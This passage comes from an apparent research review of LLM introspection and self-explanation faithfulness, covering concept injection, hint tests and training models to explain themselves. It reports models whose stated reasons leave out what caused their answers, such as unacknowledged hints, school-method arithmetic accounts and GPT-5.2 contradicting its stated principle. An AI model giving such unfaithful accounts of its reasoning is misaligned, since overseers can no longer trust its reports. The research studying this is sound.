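Results from other prompts give reason to doubt that an accurate description of introspection helped the model introspect. With the same document, accuracy reached 84% when the researchers falsely said they had fine-tuned the model's parameters towards a concept. It also reached 84% when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Nobody can yet explain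 why the wording has such large effects.

The researchers also used the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate layer's activations into probabilities as if that layer were the last. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar suppression in the late layers of their two models, even in trials where the model said it detected nothing.

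As a control, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked factual questions. Injection barely affected answers to easy ones, but it changed the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the question about injected thoughts was 39 points, so uncertainty about the answer could account for part of the effect.

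### Detecting something without knowing what

When Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and identification separately, they found a large gap. They used 821 concepts and averaged over injection strengths.

| Model | Detection at the best layer | Correct identification at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Qwen made 4,733 wrong guesses, and 75% of them were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. It seems to be Qwen's standard example of a word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when told just to name a word. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things with no apparent connection to the injected concept. If the models had detected part of the concept, they might have guessed something related, such as "cake" when the concept was bread.

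Three further experiments suggest that detection and identification depend on different processes:

- The researchers put the concept's name into the conversation before the question, as if the model had said it. Correct identification increased more than detection did at every layer. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6% to 24%.
- When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often as before. But it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer.
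- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. The injection also pushes the model towards writing about bread, and if that push lasts long enough, it can override the default guess of "apple". *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage. In its experiments, none of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when asked about the injected concept than when asked about a different one.

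Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They asked Qwen-32B which of nine concepts they had injected, and activations near the end of the network indicated the right concept almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". However, identification was best with a prompt under which detection of injections was no better than chance. The injected concept evidently persisted in the activations, but that doesn't mean the model recognised it as an injection.

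*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication with the same Llama model, under a stricter rule that counted a trial only if the model both detected and identified the concept. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their percentages and told their automatic grader to be lenient about what counted as the right concept.

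Lindsey also required Claude both to detect the injection and to name the concept, so Claude's 20% is more impressive than a 20% detection rate would be. But Lindsey kept the injection going throughout Claude's answer, so Claude might have detected a disturbance and then named the concept only because the injection leaked into its answer. Repeating the experiment with an injection that stops before the answer would show how much of the 20% depends on this leakage.

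### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, by which they mean that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could predict from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which requires the network to represent something about one of its own representations, for example that its idea of bread did not come from the text.

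A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, and the internal state would cause them, yet the rule wouldn't represent that state as its own. The researchers compare second-order computation to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain and act on a description of its own data.

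Lindsey tried to test for this indirectly, by asking the model whether it detected a thought before asking what the thought was. An urge to say "bread" wouldn't by itself make the model answer "yes" to the first question. But a simple detector of unusual activity could, so a "yes" doesn't settle whether the model represents its own state.

### Labels made from activations

Other researchers ask models to predict labels derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined one such experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). The experiment uses short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that you love her or that you hate her.

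1. The researchers record the model's activations for each sentence and find the direction in them that best separates wrong actions from acceptable ones.
2. They label each sentence 0 or 1, depending on where its activations fall along that direction.
3. In a new conversation, they show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label others.

The model's labels were right more often than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it was monitoring its activations. But the labels largely match whether an action is wrong, so the model could have learned from the examples that wrong actions get a 1, and then judged each new sentence by its meaning.

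Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the original right-or-wrong labels before finding the direction. The new labels still came from the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. This shows that the original success didn't require access to the activations. The model could still have such access and fail this test, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples.

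In another version, the labels come from the direction along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes them. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict which of three categories described how strongly their activations favoured the answer they had originally learned. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%. The classifiers were trained on many more examples than the 30 in the models' prompts, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of skill. But they show that the category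 can often be predicted from the names alone, perhaps because a model's activations favour the original answer more strongly when the place is familiar.

### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Concept injection meets the first condition because an injected concept can't be predicted from the text, whereas the labels might be. Singh and colleagues object that it doesn't test the second condition. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would still get a perfect score.

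They separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that detects injections should report no injection, while one that detects anything unusual may report one.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting some injections with very few false alarms. They also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. That could be a reasonable answer when the only other option is that nothing happened, so the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama then did little better than chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the simpler test but failed this one.

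These results are good evidence that the models don't recognise injections as injections. They are weaker evidence against introspection, because a prompt about an obsession with bread also changes the model's internal state. A model could correctly notice that bread was unusually prominent in its processing and be wrong only about why. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. They conclude that existing evidence doesn't establish introspection, but leave open whether models have it. They couldn't run the gaslight test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

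### Trained denials and the case of frontier models

Developers often train assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings. An assistant trained this way may say no when asked about an injected thought, whether or not it has detected one. This lowers its hit rate and makes a low false-alarm rate weaker evidence that it can detect injected thoughts.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite, shows how large the effect can be. Suppressing the activation pattern behind refusals in Gemma-3-27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Because both rates rose, the model may have become better at detection or just readier to say yes, and d′ helps distinguish the two. With the pattern suppressed, d′ was 1.8. The unaltered model, with its 10.8% detection rate, would match that only if its true false-alarm rate were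 about 0.1%. So the suppression probably revealed some ability that the denials had hidden, unless the original false-alarm rate was extremely low.

Base models in the same research couldn't report injections at all, so post-training seems both to create this ability and to suppress the reports. Comparing models from different companies is therefore risky, because a difference in scores could reflect how each company trained its assistant to talk about itself. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* suggests that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an Assistant character that can introspect, unlike Llama's, but a failure in Llama is consistent with that idea without testing it.

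*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reports on a year of such experiments. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how denials of mental states relate to accurate answers, and tested how much of the results he could explain without introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. His conclusion depends partly on his starting view that we shouldn't assume current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who expected training to produce it could be less sceptical after seeing the same mixed results.

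Shiller doesn't extend this verdict to frontier models. He considers them the most plausible candidates for introspection, but outsiders can't inject anything into their activations. Since he can explain similar behaviour in open models without introspection, he thinks researchers at the companies now have to show that their models are different. Anthropic could start by testing Claude with the gaslight condition and the question about another model, because Lindsey's original controls don't rule out the explanations those two tests target.

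### From a disturbance to an explanation

Even a model that reliably detected injections would be far from able to explain a decision. In the essay example, the teacher's remark about the pupil's usual mark raised the mark the assistant gave. To report this, the assistant would have to identify both the remark, among everything else it was representing, and the remark's effect on the mark. Current models are poor at identifying even a single injected concept, and the injection experiments don't test whether a model can identify what influenced its answer.

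Explaining a mark also takes a different skill from detecting anomalies. An injected concept stands out because nothing in the text accounts for it. The usual mark is in the teacher's message, and using it is a normal part of the assistant's processing. A model could notice every injection and still not know that the teacher's remark had affected the mark it gave.

A tester could use injection to look for the missing skill. Suppose that injecting the concept "generous" raises the average mark the assistant gives from 14 to 16. In half the trials, the tester also resets the later activations that determine the mark, so that "generous" is still present but the average stays at 14. The tester then asks the assistant whether an injected concept changed the mark. If it says yes in 60% of both kinds of trial, it is detecting the concept and assuming that the concept had an effect. If it says yes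 in 60% of the trials where the mark changed and 10% of those where it didn't, its answers depend on whether the concept influenced the mark.

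## Judging the explanations a model gives without special training

When a teacher asks an AI assistant to explain the mark it gave an essay, the model usually hasn't been trained to explain its own decisions. If the explanation names something in the prompt, a tester can check it with a counterfactual test, changing only that part and rerunning the model many times. For example, if the explanation cites weak evidence in the third paragraph, the tester should strengthen the evidence but keep the paragraph's length and tone the same, since either could also affect the mark. The tester should separately change things the explanation didn't mention, because an explanation can name a real cause and leave out a more important one.

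*Would this change your answer?* describes a system that runs such experiments automatically. A Claude model reads other models' answers to real users' prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour and tests 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, for one or two dollars per case. One user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, for example as 2 to 9. When the system renamed the two inputs a and b, Gemma misstated it in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names caused most of the errors. If Gemma had attributed the errors to rounding, this experiment would have shown that its explanation left out the main cause.

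A model can also explain an answer by naming a change that would have altered it, such as "With two more sources, I would have given 16". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts such an explanation as faithful if the change does alter the model's answer, and also considers how small the change is. When asked for any change that would work, models tend to propose one so large that it reveals little about how they decide, but when asked for the smallest one, they tend to propose a change that has no effect.

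### Plausible reasons

Psychologists tested people's explanations in a similar way long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned the position.

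Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their view, people asked to explain a choice usually name whatever cause seems plausible. These answers can still be right, because the real cause is often the plausible one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the conclusion, arguing that sceptics who cite the stockings study have misidentified what the shoppers could have introspected about.

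Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they put worked multiple-choice examples in the prompt, with the right answer always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on a new question, even when the answer there was wrong. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and did not mention the pattern. Across the tasks, such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36%.

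### The hint test

Most later studies use a simpler version. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a suggested answer added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its explanation gives the professor's opinion as a reason.

Suppose a tester does this with 400 questions, each time suggesting a wrong option that the model didn't choose the first time.

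| | Explanation gives the hint as a reason | Explanation doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model switches to the hinted answer | 40 | 60 |
| Model doesn't switch | 30 | 270 |

The model switched on 100 questions and acknowledged the hint on 40 of them, so its acknowledgement rate is 40%. But the hint may not have caused some of the switches, because adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change an answer. So the tester repeats the test with a neutral sentence, such as "A Stanford professor teaches this subject". If the model moves to the same wrong option on 20 of the 400 questions, about 20 of the 100 switches would have happened without the professor's opinion, and explanations of those switches that left it out would be correct. If all 20 are among the 60 switches where the model didn't acknowledge the hint, then it acknowledged the hint in 40 of the 80 cases where the hint mattered, or 50%.

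The acknowledgement rate also ignores the bottom row of the table. A model could score 100% by blaming the hint every time, whether or not it had any effect. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a score by Siegel and colleagues that uses all four cells. It is the correlation between whether the hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For the table above, this is

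(40 × 270 − 60 × 30) / √(100 × 300 × 70 × 330) ≈ 0.34

where 1 would mean that the model gives the hint as a reason exactly when it mattered. A model that blamed the hint in 95 of the 100 switches and 285 of the other 300 cases would have an acknowledgement rate of 95% and a correlation of 0.

In studies of this kind, the hint usually points to a wrong answer, which makes a bad explanation easy to spot. But an explanation can also be factually correct and still misstate why the model gave its answer, and checking it against a textbook won't reveal the error. Suppose a model is asked which metal has the lowest melting point. Without a hint, it answers gallium. When a professor recommends mercury, it switches to mercury and explains that mercury melts at about −39 °C. That is true and a good reason to choose mercury, but the model presumably had the same fact available the first time and still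 chose gallium, so the fact alone doesn't explain the switch.

Models may be especially likely to leave out hints like this one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead the model to look at mercury again, recall its melting point and choose it for that reason. The explanation would then describe a real step but leave out what prompted it. To distinguish this from a made-up justification, the tester could remove the hint and give the model the melting points of both metals. If the model still chooses mercury, the melting points can produce the answer without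 the professor's opinion.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested for that influence in Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changed. They found that the influence varied greatly between tasks.

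Even when a model's written reasoning influences its answer, it may leave out some of what produced that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, then uses the correct value, 13 cm, a few lines later without noting the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have done some of the work without writing it down.

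In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

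Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had also tested. Young attributes the difference between the two studies to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so it doesn't show that models became more honest.

The results depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a case counted as acknowledged if the reasoning contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and a panel of three models judged only the remaining cases.

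| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

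Nearly all the reasoning that followed the professor's advice mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of it admitted relying on the advice. A model can mention an expert's opinion and then present its conclusion as independent, so both percentages could be correct. A tester has to decide which one answers their question.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a cruder keyword comparison, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the models may just write short answers that leave out most of their reasoning.

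The source of a hint matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views. When an answer matched the preference, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than if the same text came from the user. It was also less likely to do so if the model had to infer the preference. Some omissions may have been correct, because a model that took one of two sides without considering the preference would still match it about half the time. But match rates were broadly similar in all conditions (43% to 58%), so chance matches probably don't explain the whole difference.

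### How Claude added 36 and 59

Changing the prompt can't always expose a false explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it used parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, partly with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another determined the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the routes gave 95.

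When asked how it had got the answer, Haiku, like the shoppers, gave the explanation that people would expect. It described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The method is correct, and Haiku's training data must have contained it many times, but nothing in that data described Haiku's own routes.

Barez and colleagues call this explanation incomplete rather than false. That seems too generous, because carrying the 1 is part of a different procedure from the one the researchers traced.

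Changing the numbers would not have revealed the problem, because Haiku should answer 96 to 36 + 60 whether it uses the school method or the parallel routes. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to intervene in the network, for example by suppressing the features that estimate the size of the sum. If Haiku really added digit by digit, that should not change its answer. Mistakes on longer numbers might also help, since forgetting to carry produces different errors from misjudging the size of the total.

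### Do explanations help an observer predict the model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, rather than trying to catch models leaving something out. For example, a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, another language model, sees the patient's details and the first model's answer. It then predicts the first model's answer for a second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

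The researchers took these cases from real data on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, incomes and bank marketing, and added moral dilemmas about which people a car should hit. Outside the dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs and averaged the predictions of five observers. Their measure, the normalised simulatability gain, is

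(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. For Claude Opus 4.5, the observers were right 74.0% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. Accuracy rose by 7.4 of a possible 26 percentage points, a gain of 28.4%. A gain of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that they made predictions worse.

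| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, and the table includes the lowest and the highest. Very small models explained themselves less well, but above a modest size, more capable models had no clear advantage. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

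The gain varied widely between subjects. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where it was negative for some models, including Gemma 3 12B (−30.4%).

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle implied driving straight.

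The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. Across the ten models they give figures for, this happened in between 5.8% of cases (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B). These figures may include cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway. Still, someone who relies on a single explanation for an important decision can't tell whether it is misleading, even if explanations help on average.

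### Another model's explanation works almost as well

Explanations might help observers without revealing anything about the particular model. When a small change in the case left the model's answer the same, observers who had no explanation wrongly predicted a different answer 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Any sensible account of why a patient seems ill might reduce these errors.

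To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer to the same question. Observers did slightly better with the original explanations. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations produced an average gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for other models' explanations. It was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% compared with 33.2%.

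In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, junior position, age and education. The researchers then changed the case so that the employee had been there longer and had more education. Five observers used each model's explanation to predict its new answer, and all five were right about GPT-5.2 and wrong about Claude.

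The researchers see the advantage as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is consistent across model families and also appears in Gemma 3, which doesn't write hidden reasoning that it could consult. But other models' explanations produce about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself.

The comparison is also less demanding than a strict test of privileged access, because the other models were explaining their own answers, not GPT-5.2's, and hadn't seen any of its earlier decisions. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of those decisions might notice that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to time at the company, and write a better explanation than GPT-5.2 does.

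### Reports that follow the wording

A self-report that describes a state should stay the same when the state does, even if the surrounding language changes. Szeider (2026) calls this semantic invariance in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for it in March 2026.

Each model had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With each action, the model rated its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool described as resetting its "internal processing state" and relieving strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete, and the task remained impossible.

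After the models used the tool, their next rating was 1.17 points lower on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, which had already reported little strain, to 1.52 for Gemini. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in every model, and none in Claude. This makes it less likely that the models simply used the tools when their ratings had peaked and would have fallen anyway. The soothing description lowered the ratings even when Szeider paired it with a neutral message.

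Szeider then told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool. Claude stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable result.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief. Or the description may have changed something in their processing, which they then reported correctly, as a patient's pain can really ease after a sugar pill. Ratings alone can't show which is right. In both cases, a low rating is poor evidence that the task is going well.

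This result doesn't contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because a model could be bad at rating its strain and still be reasonably good at giving the reasons for its answers. But a tester can apply the same method to reasons. In the essay example, the teacher's remark about the pupil's usual mark raised the assistant's average from 12.4 to 14.1. The tester adds a line to the assistant's instructions falsely saying that a fairness filter now removes the influence of earlier marks. The tester then deletes the remark and checks that the average still falls by the same amount, since the new line might have changed how the assistant marks. If the fall is the same but the assistant now denies more often that the remark mattered, its explanation depends on the wording of its instructions and not on what caused the mark.

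### Useful but false, true but useless

An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour and still be wrong about what causes it. Suppose the assistant gives higher marks to longer essays but explains that it rewards strong arguments. Suppose also that in 90 of 100 test pairs, the longer essay has the stronger argument. An observer who believes the explanation will correctly predict which essay gets the higher mark in those 90. If the same observer would have been right in 60 pairs without the explanation, the normalised gain is 75%, twice that of any model in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

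The real data in that study could have the same problem when two features change together. If the second patient is older and has higher blood pressure than the first, a model that responds only to age can wrongly attribute its answer to blood pressure, and observers will still predict that answer correctly. Choosing pairs that differ in only one feature would prevent this, but would miss cases where a model responds to a combination of features.

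A true explanation can also produce little or no gain. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells the teacher that the remark about the pupil's usual mark led it to give a higher mark. If none of the other essays come with such a remark, the explanation won't help an observer predict their marks, so the gain will be zero. The gain will also be small if the observer could already guess how the assistant decides.

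Which of these failures matters depends on what people want from the explanation. A teacher who only wants to predict how the assistant will mark the rest of the class can use the false explanation that it marks essays on their arguments, as long as the longer essays usually have better arguments. But a pupil who believes the explanation and improves the argument without adding any words will get the same mark as before.

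A tester can find out which kind of explanation this is by varying argument strength and length separately. The tester writes 50 pairs of essays that have the same length but differ in the strength of their arguments, and 50 pairs that make the same argument at different lengths. If the assistant rewards strong arguments, its marks should differ within the pairs in the first set but not the second. If it rewards length, its marks should differ only within the pairs in the second set, however well its explanation predicted the original 100 pairs.

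## Training a model to explain its own behaviour

Developers can use counterfactual tests to train a model as well as to judge it. They ask the marking assistant, "What mark would you have given without the remark about the pupil's usual mark?" They then delete the remark, rerun the model to find the true answer, and fine-tune the model to give that answer to the question.

### The recipe

1. **Collect behaviour.** The developers run the model on thousands of essays that come with such a remark and record the marks.
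2. **Intervene to get true labels.** They delete the remark, rerun the model and write down the result as an explanation, such as "The mark would fall to 12" or "The mark would stay at 14".
3. **Train on the explanations.** They put the question after the original prompt and fine-tune the model to give the recorded explanation.
4. **Hold behaviour steady.** During the same training, they penalise the model for marking essays differently from before.
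5. **Test on fresh cases.** They ask about new essays, then rerun the trained model with and without the remark to see which explanations are true of it now.

The labels have to vary. If the remark almost never changes the mark, the model can score well by always answering "The mark would stay the same". Guo and colleagues ran into this problem when studying refusals, because their model refused nearly every harmful request whatever else the prompt contained. Li also warns about obvious cases. Anyone can tell that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can learn to say so without learning anything about itself.

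Labels also become outdated, because training a model to explain its marks changes the parameters that produce those marks. Suppose that before training, deleting the remark changes the mark on 600 of 1,000 essays. After training, deleting it no longer changes the mark on 200 of those 600, but does change the mark on 50 others. The old labels are then wrong for 250 essays, so a model that had learned them perfectly would describe itself correctly only 75% of the time. Li lists three options: relabel continuously, relabel at intervals, or keep the old labels and hope that behaviour doesn't change much.

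### Explaining a frozen copy

A simpler approach is to explain a model that doesn't change. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, kept the original model frozen and trained a copy of it to explain the original. They also trained other models to explain the same original, and taught three kinds of explanation:

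- **Features.** A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something, such as city names. The researchers inserted the direction into the prompt in place of a word and asked what it encodes.
- **Copied activations.** The researchers took activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and put them into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.
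- **Removed hints.** The model saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict what the model would answer without the hint.

For the last two, an explanation counted as correct only if it got both the change and the new answer right.

| Task | Model explained | Its own copy | The other model | Its own copy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
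| Copied activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removed hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removed hints | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

A copy of each model explained that model better than the other model did, and the same was true of features. When a judge rated how well descriptions of Llama's features matched the reference, Llama's copy scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70. Llama's copy also needed less data. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, it reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. This matters because labels are expensive to produce.

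The feature results seem to depend on how similar the explaining model's activations are to those of the model it describes. Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model with nearly the same activations as Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's features as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did. Llama-3.1-70B is far more capable but scored only 64. Its score rose to 74 after Li and colleagues trained a translation between its activations and Llama-3.1-8B's.

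The hint results have another possible explanation. The hint named one of four options at random, so it should have differed from Qwen's own answer about 75% of the time. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 67% of questions. If Qwen had been following the hint in all of those cases, it followed almost nine in ten of the hints that disagreed with its own answer. An explainer could therefore do well by answering the question as if there were no hint and checking whether the hint agreed. Qwen's copy would arrive at the same answer as Qwen, while Llama would arrive at its own. Critics made the same objection to *Looking Inward*.

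### Explanations that follow the model as it changes

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model trained on old labels explains its old behaviour or its current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier answers and minimised a loss with two terms:

loss = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the recorded explanation e after the question q. The second term, which the researchers call a regulariser, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities p₀ and the current model's probabilities p for an answer y to an ordinary prompt x. The number λ sets the regulariser's weight.

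Suppose the model gives the right explanation a probability of 0.5, so the first term is 0.69. Before training, it answered A with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2, and now those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The second term is then 0.09, and with λ = 1 the loss is 0.78. Training can lower the loss by making the right explanation more probable or by moving the answer probabilities back toward their old values.

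The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions with hints. In the second, it judged who was at fault in stories from the online forum Reddit, and the explanation had to predict whether its verdict depended on an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. The third was about whether the model's refusal of a request depended on the user's stated role, such as a sex-education teacher.

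After training, they compared each explanation with what was true of the original model ("Orig") and what was true of the trained model ("Self"). If the model were imitating the labels, its explanations should match Orig better. They found that the explanations matched Self better on all three tasks, a result they write as "Self > Orig" and call introspective coupling.

Suppose a new question asks for the capital of Australia and includes a hint that the answer is Sydney. The original model answered Sydney with the hint and Canberra without it, so the correct description of the effect of removing the hint was "The answer would change to Canberra". Training has slightly altered the model, and it now answers Canberra even with the hint. If the trained model says "The answer would stay Canberra", it correctly describes its own behaviour but not that of the original model, which supplied its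 training labels.

The two scores can differ only on questions where the model's current and old answers disagree. On those questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour rather than its old behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals. For example, suppose the two answers agree on 840 of 1,000 hint questions, and the model explains 756 of those correctly. On the other 160, its explanations match its current behaviour 126 times and its old behaviour 34 times. Its Self score is then 88.2% and its Orig score 79.0%, close to the measured 88% and 78.5%.

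Without the regulariser, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. The model's behaviour also changed much more. During training, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on about 54% of questions, compared with about 86% with the regulariser.

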